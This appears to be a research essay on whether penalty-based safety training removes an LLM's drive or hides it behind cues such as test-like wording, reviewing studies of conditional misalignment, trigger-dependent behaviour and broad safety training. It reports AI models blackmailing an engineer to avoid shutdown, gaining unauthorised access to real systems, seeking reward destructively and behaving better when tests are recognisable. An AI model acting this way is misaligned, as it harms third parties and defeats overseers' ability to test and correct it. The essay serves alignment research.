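Now suppose that all the penalized contexts share a cue that the rewarded ones lack. Scenarios that developers write to test a model might all sound slightly artificial, for instance. Let g be the change in flattery that the model learns to attach to this cue. The strengths are then

sᵢ = 1 + d + g + eᵢ in each penalized context

sⱼ = 1 + d + eⱼ in each rewarded context

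Every penalty pushes on d and g equally. The rewards push d back up, but they don't affect g, because the cue is absent there. When training has met all its targets, the two changes are related by

d = g / (1 + K)

and g itself is −1 / (1 + 1/(K + 1) + 1/N). The number of penalized contexts doesn't appear in the relation between d and g. Adding more of them strengthens both changes in the same proportion, so it can't shift the correction from the cue to the drive.

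With no rewarded contexts, d and g are equal, and each removes slightly less than half of the flattery. More than half of the drive therefore remains wherever the cue is absent, no matter how many contexts the developers penalize. With 20 penalized and 20 rewarded contexts, about 96 percent remains.

| Penalized contexts (N) | Rewarded contexts (K) | Flattery in a new context with the cue | Flattery in a new context without the cue |
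|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.05% | 50% |
| 20 | 20 | 5% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 95% |

The difference between the last two columns matters for testing because a held-out context that the same developers write in the same style probably contains the same cue. If so, the model would pass the test almost perfectly and still flatter users elsewhere.

How easily the model can use the cue matters more than the number of contexts. Suppose a unit of change in g has b times the effect on behavior. With no rewarded contexts and very many penalized ones, the share of the drive that survives without the cue approaches

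b² / (1 + b²)

An obvious cue with b = 3 preserves 90 percent of the drive, while a faint one with b = 1/3 preserves only 10 percent. So the reply that a rule about tests may misfire is strong only if tests are hard to recognize. Developers could also penalize flattery where the cue is absent, but they would first have to identify the cue.

### Poisonous fish and Python strings

Experiments on emergent misalignment show that language models learn cues like this. In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves in baked cod, while all the other recipes were safe. The arithmetic is the same as for penalties but with the signs reversed, because the safe recipes limit any general change and the word "fish" marks the contexts where the training data contains the bad behavior.

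The researchers then asked questions unrelated to cooking, each in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea. When poisonous recipes made up 20 percent of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. For a question about making a quick buck, the rate rose from 0 to 4.3 percent when the user asked about the maritime industry. The misaligned answers went well beyond bad recipes, so mentioning fish or the sea triggered broad misalignment.

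GPT-4.1's misalignment was less contained. Even with only 10 percent poisonous recipes, it gave some misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and it gave more of them as the share of bad data rose. A change in behavior can therefore depend mostly, but not entirely, on a cue, as in the illustration.

Another experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. The cue was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that asked the model to format its answer as a Python string. Without this prompt, misalignment stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90 percent insecure code. With the prompt, misalignment was 22.3 percent for GPT-4o and 31.2 percent for GPT-4.1 when insecure code made up a fifth of the data, and 25.0 and 43.3 percent when it made up 90 percent. A developer who ran only the standard test, without the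 prompt, would have seen hardly any difference between these models and safe ones.

The follow-up experiment is closer to a penalty because it tried to correct a model that was already misaligned. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 ordinary chats with good answers. After all 10,000, misalignment was near zero without the coding prompt and 0.41 percent with it. The researchers stress that the rate is ten times as high with the prompt. But 0.41 percent is only about ten of 2,400 answers (100 answers to each of eight questions in each of three training runs), and two questions produced much of the misalignment.

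The correction worked well even where the cue was present. The model trained on 90 percent insecure code had a rate about 60 times as high with the same prompt. The linear illustration implies a much worse result, because later training without the cue never changes g, so about half of the bad behavior should have survived whenever the coding prompt appeared. Good answers in ordinary chats evidently changed something that the coding context also used. This supports the reply from diverse training, though an older drive might be harder to change this way.

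The two experiments also differ in a way that matches the role of K. Training on the mixed data kept reinforcing the bad behavior under the cue while teaching good behavior elsewhere, whereas in the follow-up experiment that reinforcement had stopped. This could explain much of the difference between 22.3 and 0.41 percent, although the experiments also used different amounts of data.

### Cues that nobody would guess

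Cues would be easier to remove if developers could list them, but *Conditional misalignment* suggests that they often can't. Some of its experiments used inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction requesting or excusing the bad behavior during training and leaves it out afterwards. This is meant to make the model connect the behavior with the instruction and otherwise behave normally.

In one case, the training data included answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, written in a distinctive format. When a question included that format, models trained without an inoculation prompt identified themselves as Hitler 31 percent of the time. The researchers trained other models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but almost always did when the training prompt was restored. The opposite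 instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the behavior back, as did unrelated prompts that shared only a few words with the original. The results varied widely between training runs. A second inoculation prompt worked more as intended, and only close paraphrases of it brought the behavior back.

Most of these experiments trained models on text from other sources, whereas penalties usually act on a model's own outputs, which may weaken these cues. When GPT-4.1 was trained under an inoculation prompt on wrong trivia answers written by another model, 21.6 percent of its answers to general questions under that prompt were misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the figure was 11.6 percent, and the misalignment no longer appeared under prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning. In a similar experiment, training on a model's own answers helped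 DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. None of the experiments used reinforcement learning, so we don't yet know how strongly penalties create cues of this kind.

### A cue with no contrast

In the fish and code experiments, the model could compare good examples with bad ones and learn the difference. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) tested whether this comparison is necessary by fine-tuning three open models on only harmful advice. Every question ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag.

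Misalignment stayed largely behind the cue anyway. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the three models.

| Subject of the harmful advice | Misaligned answers without the instruction | Misaligned answers with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.0–1.0% | 12.2–22.8% |
| Sports | 1.3–2.5% | 8.8–26.3% |
| Finance | 6.3–16.3% | 21.3–40.0% |

Adding about a third as many examples of good medical advice as of harmful advice, all of which lacked the instruction, made little difference. With the good examples added, the rates were 0.2 to 0.5 percent without the instruction and 11.8 to 21.8 percent with it.

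This corresponds to K = 0, where, in the illustration, half the change goes to the drive and half to a cue that is no easier to learn. The finance results roughly match this. For medicine, almost the whole change depended on the cue, as if b were large. But these rates count only clearly misaligned answers. Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn a general change too weak to show up in its answers, so the drive may have changed more than the medical figures suggest.

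Saxena attributes the difference between subjects to how much each overlaps with general knowledge. Ideas about risk and return come up in many settings, which would make bad financial advice harder to confine to a cue. The study didn't test this explanation. If it is right, penalties on a drive that operates in many ordinary situations should also be harder to confine.

The models also responded to instructions similar to the original. In one model, two rewordings produced 11.2 and 10.0 percent misaligned answers, compared with 21.8 percent for the original. Another model learned bad advice together with an instruction to begin with "it looks like a duck". It was misaligned 17.5 percent of the time under that instruction and 23.8 percent of the time under a version about the duck quacking. A cue that generalizes like this is more useful to a model learning when penalties apply, because the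 model would also recognize tests worded differently from earlier ones.

### Breaking the link

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) describes conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation, in which the model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the behavior in training. If every user who describes a legal problem gets a bad answer, and nobody else does, the description alone predicts the bad answer, so the model doesn't have to take into account what the user is asking for.

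Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad advice about security, law or medicine. Mixing in a fifth as many generic examples of good behavior reduced the share of misaligned answers to general questions from more than a third to between 1.9 and 5.6 percent. But a single sentence about the user's situation, such as a description of a legal problem, raised that share to 18.9 percent for security, 41.9 percent for law and 58.2 percent for medicine.

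Mai and Kaczér then replaced half of the generic examples with copies of the other half. Each copy kept its good answer but included an added sentence from the bad-advice data about a user's situation. The misalignment rates with the cue fell to 2.6, 6.1 and 12.8 percent, without increasing the amount of data. Copies without an added sentence had no such effect.

Sentences taken from everyday chats produced about three quarters of the improvement over plain copies, even though they had nothing to do with security, law or medicine. This suggests that much of the cue was the form of the prompt, in which the user describes a situation before asking for something. So developers may be able to weaken a cue without identifying its exact content, as long as they vary the right aspect of the prompts.

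The model still gave bad advice on more than 92 percent of the questions that directly asked for it, as intended, because the method is meant to stop misalignment from spreading while leaving the fine-tuned skill intact. But this result is a warning for anyone who wants to remove a drive, because breaking one link between a cue and a behavior may leave the behavior attached to a more specific cue, in this case the request itself.

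### Wording, format and length

Even an irrelevant sentence can become a cue if it appears in every training example. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) reports experiments in seven settings, some of which added fixed statements such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise" during training. In most settings, the model showed some of the learned traits less when the statement was absent. In a setting that taught the model to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant statements instead made the traits spread more.

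Rewording an inoculation prompt in thousands of ways often helped the desired trait appear without the prompt, though it usually helped the unwanted trait too. This supports the idea that variety weakens cues. But the same article notes that a model trained with many different system prompts can still behave differently without one, because the markers around the system prompt never changed. Developers who penalize flattery in hundreds of differently worded scenarios could have the same problem if all the scenarios share a template.

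Answer length can mislead researchers in a similar way. Rao and colleagues at first saw what looked like a quick and lasting cure, both with a minimal adapter and with one that had far more capacity. The effect largely disappeared once the good answers were about as long as the bad ones. Training on medical advice showed similar trends.

The model may have first learned to write longer answers, because all the good examples were longer, and this may have moved it away from the style in which it had learned to give bad advice. The experiment doesn't establish this, but it does show that a difference unrelated to the advice itself can make a correction look faster and more lasting than it is. Measurements inside the model wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because changes in the direction of the adapter's parameters didn't reliably match changes in behavior.

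Measured misalignment also depends on the length of the test questions. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that mixing in good examples consistently reduced misalignment, and that carefully chosen examples worked even when they added only 5 percent to the data. Other researchers disagreed about whether the method works. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, presented at ICML in 2026, looked for the cause in two sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that no single property of the good examples explained the disagreement. Much of it came from the standard test's short questions, and longer questions substantially changed the measured misalignment.

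The ICML study also found a region in the model's internal activity that predicted whether a set of good examples would work. Rewriting examples to fall within this region substantially reduced misalignment in both models. How a model represents its training examples may therefore matter more than how varied they look to a person.

Penalized answers could easily differ in length from preferred ones. Suppose the penalized answers are all short and enthusiastic, while the preferred ones are three paragraphs of careful criticism. A model could satisfy every comparison by writing longer answers while keeping its drive to flatter. To rule this out, developers could include short honest answers among the preferred ones and long flattering answers among the penalized ones, and test the model with both short and long questions.

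## Tests of whether broad safety training reaches new situations

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained models to misbehave and measured how far the misbehavior spread. AI companies have also trained models to behave well in some situations and tested them in others. These studies come closer to the test in held-out contexts, and they use large models and much the same kinds of training as real products.

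### Practicing for the test

In 2025 Anthropic tested AI models from several companies in fictional scenarios where unethical actions would serve the models' goals. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to remove this behavior, mainly in experiments with its model Claude Sonnet 4. The main measure is the average rate of misbehavior in three scenarios, which tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

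The researchers first trained the model on scenarios similar to those in the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Training on these lowered the misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 percent.

One likely reason is that selecting the good transcripts changed very little. Suppose the model wrote the transcripts itself and already resisted in 78 percent of the training scenarios, as it did in the test. The KL divergence between the selected transcripts and the model's ordinary behavior is then only

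−log₂(0.78) ≈ 0.36 bits

per transcript. The transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens each, so nearly everything in them was text the model would have written anyway.

The researchers then tried to improve the responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt while Claude was writing them, for example to be open about uncertainty and to work within society's rules. They removed the instruction before training. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas many of the old ones had simply passed over the chance to misbehave. Training on the best version reduced misalignment to about 3 percent, and a larger dataset of the same kind reduced it to about 1 percent.

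But a model can do well in these scenarios without behaving better elsewhere. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on held-out measures from Anthropic's automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, but this is what one would expect if Sonnet 4.5 had learned to behave better only in scenarios like the test.

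### Advice for someone else

The most efficient training data put the user in the dilemma instead of the AI. In each conversation, a user asked for advice on a problem where breaking a norm or evading oversight would help them reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

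| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, selected for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's broader assessment. This result matters more because neither the advice nor the test-like scenarios were written to match that assessment.

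Most of the benefit came from the last step in preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote its draft responses to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, misalignment was 19 percent, barely lower than before training. The users' dilemmas were the same in both cases, so the new type of situation had almost no effect without better responses.

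Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behavior can work better than demonstrating the behavior alone. In their examples, models often wrote before the advice training that using an engineer's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, but did it anyway because they were instructed to serve American interests. After the training, a model listed five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethics and accepted its own shutdown.

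The earlier models already recognized the blackmail, so the training probably didn't work mainly by improving knowledge of right and wrong. It may have strengthened a motive to act ethically or taught a habit of weighing options in writing before acting. Either could help in new contexts, but only the motive would be a drive.

### Missing tools and the name Claude

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original blackmail. The safety training might have accidentally encouraged it, training for other abilities might have caused it, or the safety training might not have covered situations of this kind. They now think the lack of coverage was largely responsible. Most of the data Anthropic used to train Claude 4 in good conduct was ordinary chats without tools, so a model could learn to behave well in chats but revert to its earlier behavior when it had tools and a task.

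In one version of the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Good behavior seems to have depended partly on the name as a cue, which is the reverse of conditional misalignment. Sonnet 4 still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude, so the name can't explain the whole problem. Later models also distinguished somewhat between themselves and the Claude character. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude believed than when they asked what it believed itself.

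To test whether more variety would help, the researchers modified chats in which users made harmful requests. They added tool descriptions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described a situation that seemed to justify the request. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them. Reinforcement learning on a mix of the original and modified chats improved behavior in the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios faster than training on the original chats alone.

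This fits the idea that the absence of tools had served as a cue, and that this cue becomes less useful when some of the safety training includes tools. But the effect was modest. Kutasov and colleagues call it substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" in their results.

The researchers also tried to change what the model had learned about AI characters, since much of that probably came from science fiction. They trained models on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behaved admirably, none of which targeted blackmail. With a large, carefully built collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. If the training works by changing which characters a model is likely to play, this result supports the persona explanation for why different kinds of bad behavior occur together.

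### From health advice to computer code

The OpenAI team that had found weak correlations among alignment tests also tried to change the suspected common cause of those correlations. Jagadeesh and colleagues chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated conversations that called for these traits in twelve domains. In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes. A good answer avoids making a risky software update to the whole fleet just for appearances.

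The researchers replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the relevant trait. They compared this model with one that received the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

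In a stricter experiment, the 5 percent consisted only of conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average gain was 11.3 points. Its score for good behavior rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on impossible coding tasks, which tempt a model to cheat. It also became less likely to deceive people in its written reasoning. Its improvement on a general test of misalignment was small enough to be due to chance. Another model, trained without any health or science conversations, improved on health tests.

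Separate exceptions for health topics would not stop a model from cheating at programming, so something that affects both must have changed, whether a motive, a persona or a general way of reasoning. The result also weakens the case that training must be varied, since training in one domain had broad effects, much as bad medical advice did in the experiments on emergent misalignment. But the health conversations varied in the traits they called for, and no comparison on the same tests shows whether adding domains made the change broader.

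### Other explanations for the gains

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the new conversations alone had improved the model, regardless of what it learned to do in them. They kept the conversations but replaced the reward for beneficial traits with one for general helpfulness and following instructions. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the original version had improved significantly on seven. Together with Anthropic's experiment on rewriting advice, this shows that varied situations achieve little by themselves and that the benefit depends on which behavior the training favors.

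A model can also score well on safety tests by refusing to answer. On the alignment tests, refusals rose from 13.2 percent with the usual training to 23.9 percent with the new training, and in everyday chats from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. When the researchers compared only the cases in which both models answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals don't fully explain its better scores. But this comparison doesn't show how the new model would have behaved in the cases where it refused, and a refusal filter could be hiding an unchanged drive there.

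Two of the tests with more refusals came from 2025 work by Schoen and colleagues on scheming, in which a model pursues undesirable goals while appearing aligned. Refusals rose by 10.2 points on the anti-scheming test and 16.1 points on the deceptive tool use test. On the tool use test, the new model also did better when both models answered, by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The training might also have taught the model to recognize tests. To address this, the researchers looked separately at 16 of the 53 tests, which use data from real users. The new model did better on 14 of them, so the gains aren't limited to artificial prompts. But the average gain was only 3.6 points, which implies that the average on the other 37 tests was

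(53 × 9.1 − 16 × 3.6) / 37 ≈ 11.5 points

Real conversations may leave less room for improvement because fewer of them tempt a model to misbehave. A model that behaves better when a prompt looks like a test would produce the same difference. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that awareness of being tested may have contributed.

Greater ability could explain another part of the gains. The new model scored 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on realistic software tasks. A more capable model might make fewer false claims and have less reason to cheat on code it can write properly. The reward control doesn't rule this out, because the reward for beneficial traits may have improved both conduct and ability.

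### Pressure to behave badly

If training has changed a drive, the new behavior should survive attempts to bring the old behavior back. The OpenAI team first tried to bring it back with a prompt that asked for a harmful medical persona. The prompt lowered the ordinary model's average score on five health and mental health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and lowered the score of the model with the new training from 0.455 to about 0.336. A helpful medical persona improved both models by about the same amount, so the new training hadn't made the model unresponsive to instructions in general.

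The team then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The model with the new training got worse at health questions but lost only 0.08 points on the general misalignment test, while the comparison model lost 0.36. This apparently strong resistance to emergent misalignment may come from reinforcement learning in general, because the comparison model had received none. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that extensive reinforcement learning may make some behavior harder to change whatever it rewards. The test with harmful prompts is better evidence for the new training in particular, because its two models had received equal amounts of training.

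Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution last through later safety training. They trained a small Claude model on the documents and then applied reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The benefits remained, and the model's behavior continued to improve. Training that rewards misbehavior would be a harder test, and the researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where its training encourages cheating.

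### The same examples, two different values

A training example specifies what a model should do but not why. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that the documents a model was trained on beforehand can determine which reason it learns. They trained two copies of a small language model on documents about how it was supposed to behave. One copy's documents explained certain cheese preferences by a general liking for affordable things, while the other's explained the same preferences by a liking for American culture.

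Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same chats, which expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy also preferred affordable art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The effect was weaker without the cheese chats, so this fine-tuning strengthened whichever value the documents had linked to the cheese preferences.

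The documents probably changed K, the term in Ren and Sutherland's formula that measures how much training on one input affects another. K depends on the model's current parameters, so training on the same example can carry over to art in one model and to politics in another. A penalty should work similarly. If a model represents flattery as a form of dishonesty, penalizing it may also reduce other dishonest behavior. If the model represents flattery mainly as an enthusiastic style, the penalty may make its writing duller without changing its honesty.

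The method also worked on more serious behavior. In Anthropic's scenarios where an email agent learns that it will probably be replaced, Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions 68 percent of the time and Qwen3-32B 54 percent. Training on documents about the desired behavior and then fine-tuning on simple conversations reduced these rates to 5 and 7 percent. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced them only to 48 and 14 percent.

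In another comparison, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20 percent of cases when the documents contained only rules. More detailed rules lowered this to 12 percent, and explanations of the values behind the rules lowered it to 2 percent. Reinterpreting a rule is one way to find the nearest unblocked strategy, so a better understanding of the rules' purpose helped more than added detail.

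### When two percent of the data disagrees

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that the effect of such documents can be fragile. They trained models to choose ships for trading voyages. A model could choose by profit or by a charter of seven rules. One model was trained on documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which profit and the charter led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

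The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with cases where the motives conflicted and the right answer was the more profitable ship. The model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. The reverse experiment had a smaller effect. In a model that had read about profit, examples favoring the charter reduced profitable choices from 92 to 46 percent.

A simple calculation, which Baines and colleagues don't give, suggests why so few examples can matter. Let c be the strength of the charter motive and p the strength of the profit motive. When both motives favor the same ship, the model's preference for the right ship is c + p. When they favor different ships and the profit motive is right, it is p − c. Training pushes both preferences toward 1.

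Suppose c is 0.9 and p is 0.1. The examples in which the motives agree then already have the right preference. A conflicting example raises p and lowers c by the same amount, so c + p stays at 1 and the other 98 percent of the data produces no gradient against the change. With enough training, c falls to 0 and p rises to 1.

In the earlier illustration, the contexts that rewarded flattery worked against the penalties, so developers had to outnumber or correct them. By contrast, most of the data here favors neither motive, and a few examples are enough to decide between them. This could help developers who know which motive they want to weaken and can write situations that distinguish it from better ones. But a few mistaken rewards could also undo the effect of a large training set.

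The damage was hard to notice in conversation. Models with and without the conflicting examples knew the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. Baines and colleagues compare this with Hacker-Opus, a model that other researchers trained to seek reward. Hacker-Opus took destructive actions to get reward but looked normal in chat tests. A model's statements about its values can therefore be poor evidence of what drives its actions.

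In another experiment, the documents covered all seven rules of the charter, but the fine-tuning demonstrated only five, which the models learned completely. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller one. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two rules without giving examples.

After demonstrations that fit both motives, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points in one model, but after reinforcement learning without written reasoning, they raised it by only 8 points. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter before choosing the profitable ship anyway.

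These experiments used a fictional trading world and much less training than a commercial model receives. Their results are consistent with Anthropic's, since Baines and colleagues also found that documents help when the later training supports them. But they make it seem less likely that a well-chosen explanation can compensate for rewards that favor the wrong motive.

### Rewards, demonstrations and penalties

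None of these studies tested penalties alone. Penalizing a model for calling a weak essay "brilliant" only makes that answer less likely, so the model may just call it "superb". A demonstration, such as an honest review of the essay, teaches the model what to write instead.

Reinforcement learning with rewards can also penalize answers. Many versions generate several answers to a prompt and compare each score with the average, so a low reward acts as a penalty. If three answers score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so training strengthens the first two and weakens the third. Penalties may therefore have contributed to the OpenAI results, but the graders also rewarded good answers, so the experiments can't separate the two effects.

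Anthropic's training on filtered transcripts comes closest to training a model only on what to avoid. The filter removed transcripts that contained misconduct but did not require the assistant to reason well in the rest. This training reduced misalignment by less than a third, even in scenarios that closely resembled the training scenarios. This suggests that penalties alone would change a drive less than the best results in these studies imply. The evidence isn't decisive, because the filter only left out bad transcripts, whereas a penalty would actively make them less likely.

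The studies provide good evidence that safety training can change behavior in situations that look nothing like the training data. Training on health conversations improved results on coding tests, which is especially hard to explain if the model only learned separate exceptions. The evidence that variety in training causes such changes is weaker, because only the experiment with unused tools varied the context of a request without changing the request, and its effect was small.

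The studies also measure behavior or the model's statements about its values, neither of which directly measures a drive. The gains could come from weaker bad motives or from a stronger ethical motive that usually outweighs them. A stronger ethical motive would still make the model safer, but the bad motives might affect behavior again when it is weak or inactive. Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by measuring internal features, such as the toxic persona feature, before and after broad safety training, and by testing whether activating those features still produces bad behavior.

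### How frontier models stand

Anthropic applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model starting with Claude Opus 4.5 and saw improvements. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0 percent on their current agentic misalignment tests. They add that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

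Later incidents involved behavior that such tests had not covered. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

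Claude models had also gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three other incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness could be a drive that other training strengthens, if that training rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks and rarely penalizes how it finishes them. Broad safety training would then have to counteract rewards from many other contexts.

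Good test results are also hard for outsiders to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company would very likely have noticed severe, pervasive misalignment in its models, but acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes and that some context-specific misalignment may be harder to find than expected.

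METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during that process.

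Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

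## How much variety and how much data

In Anthropic's experiments, a small dataset of advice to users worked as well as a far larger one of test-like scenarios, so a dataset's size is a poor guide to its effect. This result matters for the fifth premise of the reply from diverse training, which is that developers could build a training set with the necessary variety. That depends on which kind of variety weakens a drive.

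Developers who want to penalize flattery more thoroughly could add volume by collecting more examples from the same contexts, such as another thousand chats about essays. They could add surface variety, meaning new topics, with chats about cover letters, poems and business plans. Separating variety comes from examples in which they penalize the drive when a rival cue is absent. If every scenario so far has sounded slightly artificial, a natural-sounding chat adds separating variety even if it is about an essay, but more artificial-sounding scenarios don't, however many topics they cover.

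### Five contexts without the cue

The flattery illustration can rank these kinds of data. Let developers penalize flattery in N contexts that carry a cue and in M contexts that don't, while no context rewards it. As before, d is the change to the drive, g is the change that the model attaches to the cue, and each context has its own exception:

sᵢ = 1 + d + g + eᵢ with the cue

sⱼ = 1 + d + eⱼ without the cue

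Training brings every strength to zero, so the exceptions must equal −(1 + d + g) where the cue is present and −(1 + d) where it is absent. Gradient descent again finds the smallest sum of squares,

d² + g² + N·(1 + d + g)² + M·(1 + d)²

Let r stand for 1 + d, the share of the drive that remains in a new context without the cue. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to g is zero, which gives 1 + d + g = r/(N + 1). Putting this into the same condition for d gives r − 1 + r·N/(N + 1) + r·M = 0, and therefore

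r = 1 / (1 + N/(N + 1) + M)

| Penalized contexts with the cue (N) | Penalized contexts without it (M) | Drive remaining in a new context without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 17% |
| 20 | 5 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 14% |

The term for N can never exceed 1, no matter how many topics the developers cover, while M has no upper limit. Adding more examples from the same contexts changes neither number. Separating contexts also help counteract an obvious cue. If the cue is three times as easy to use as the drive is to change, training only in contexts with the cue leaves about 90 percent of the drive, and adding five contexts without the cue reduces this to 16 percent.

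These percentages aren't predictions about a real model. If exceptions are ten times as easy to learn, 20 contexts with the cue leave 86 percent of the drive, and adding five without it only lowers this to 82 percent. Reaching 14 percent would take about 580 contexts without the cue. The ranking doesn't change, because one more context without the cue always weakens the drive at least as much as one more with it. But nobody has measured how easy exceptions and cues are to learn for a real drive, so the illustration can't show how many contexts are needed.

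### Counting environments

The illustration has a single cue, whereas real contexts differ in many features at once. Some machine learning theorists study how many environments a learner needs to deal with this problem. An environment here is a source of data with its own peculiarities, such as one hospital or one country.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so it learns the landscapes and fails on a cow at the beach. If 80 percent of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90 percent in another's, the link between cows and grass varies between the countries, but the link between cows and their shape doesn't. A learner that compares the two countries can therefore learn to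 ignore the grass, while one that pools all the pictures may go on using it. Splitting a single collection at random doesn't help, because the link between cows and grass is about the same in both halves.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation of the data for which the same classifier is best in every environment. In a small example, a quantity X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The noise variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ is 1 in both. For X₂ it is 0.95 in one and 0.98 in the other, and this small difference is enough to show that X₂ is unreliable.

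For linear problems, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds relationships that hold everywhere if it has more than

d − r + d/r

environments, where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is the number of independent directions that the representation keeps. With 100 dimensions, a representation that keeps 10 needs more than 100 environments, and one that keeps 50 needs more than 52. The proof assumes that the noise is unrelated to the stable features and that the environments differ from one another in enough independent ways. In practice two environments were often sufficient. The researchers could not extend the proof to nonlinear problems.

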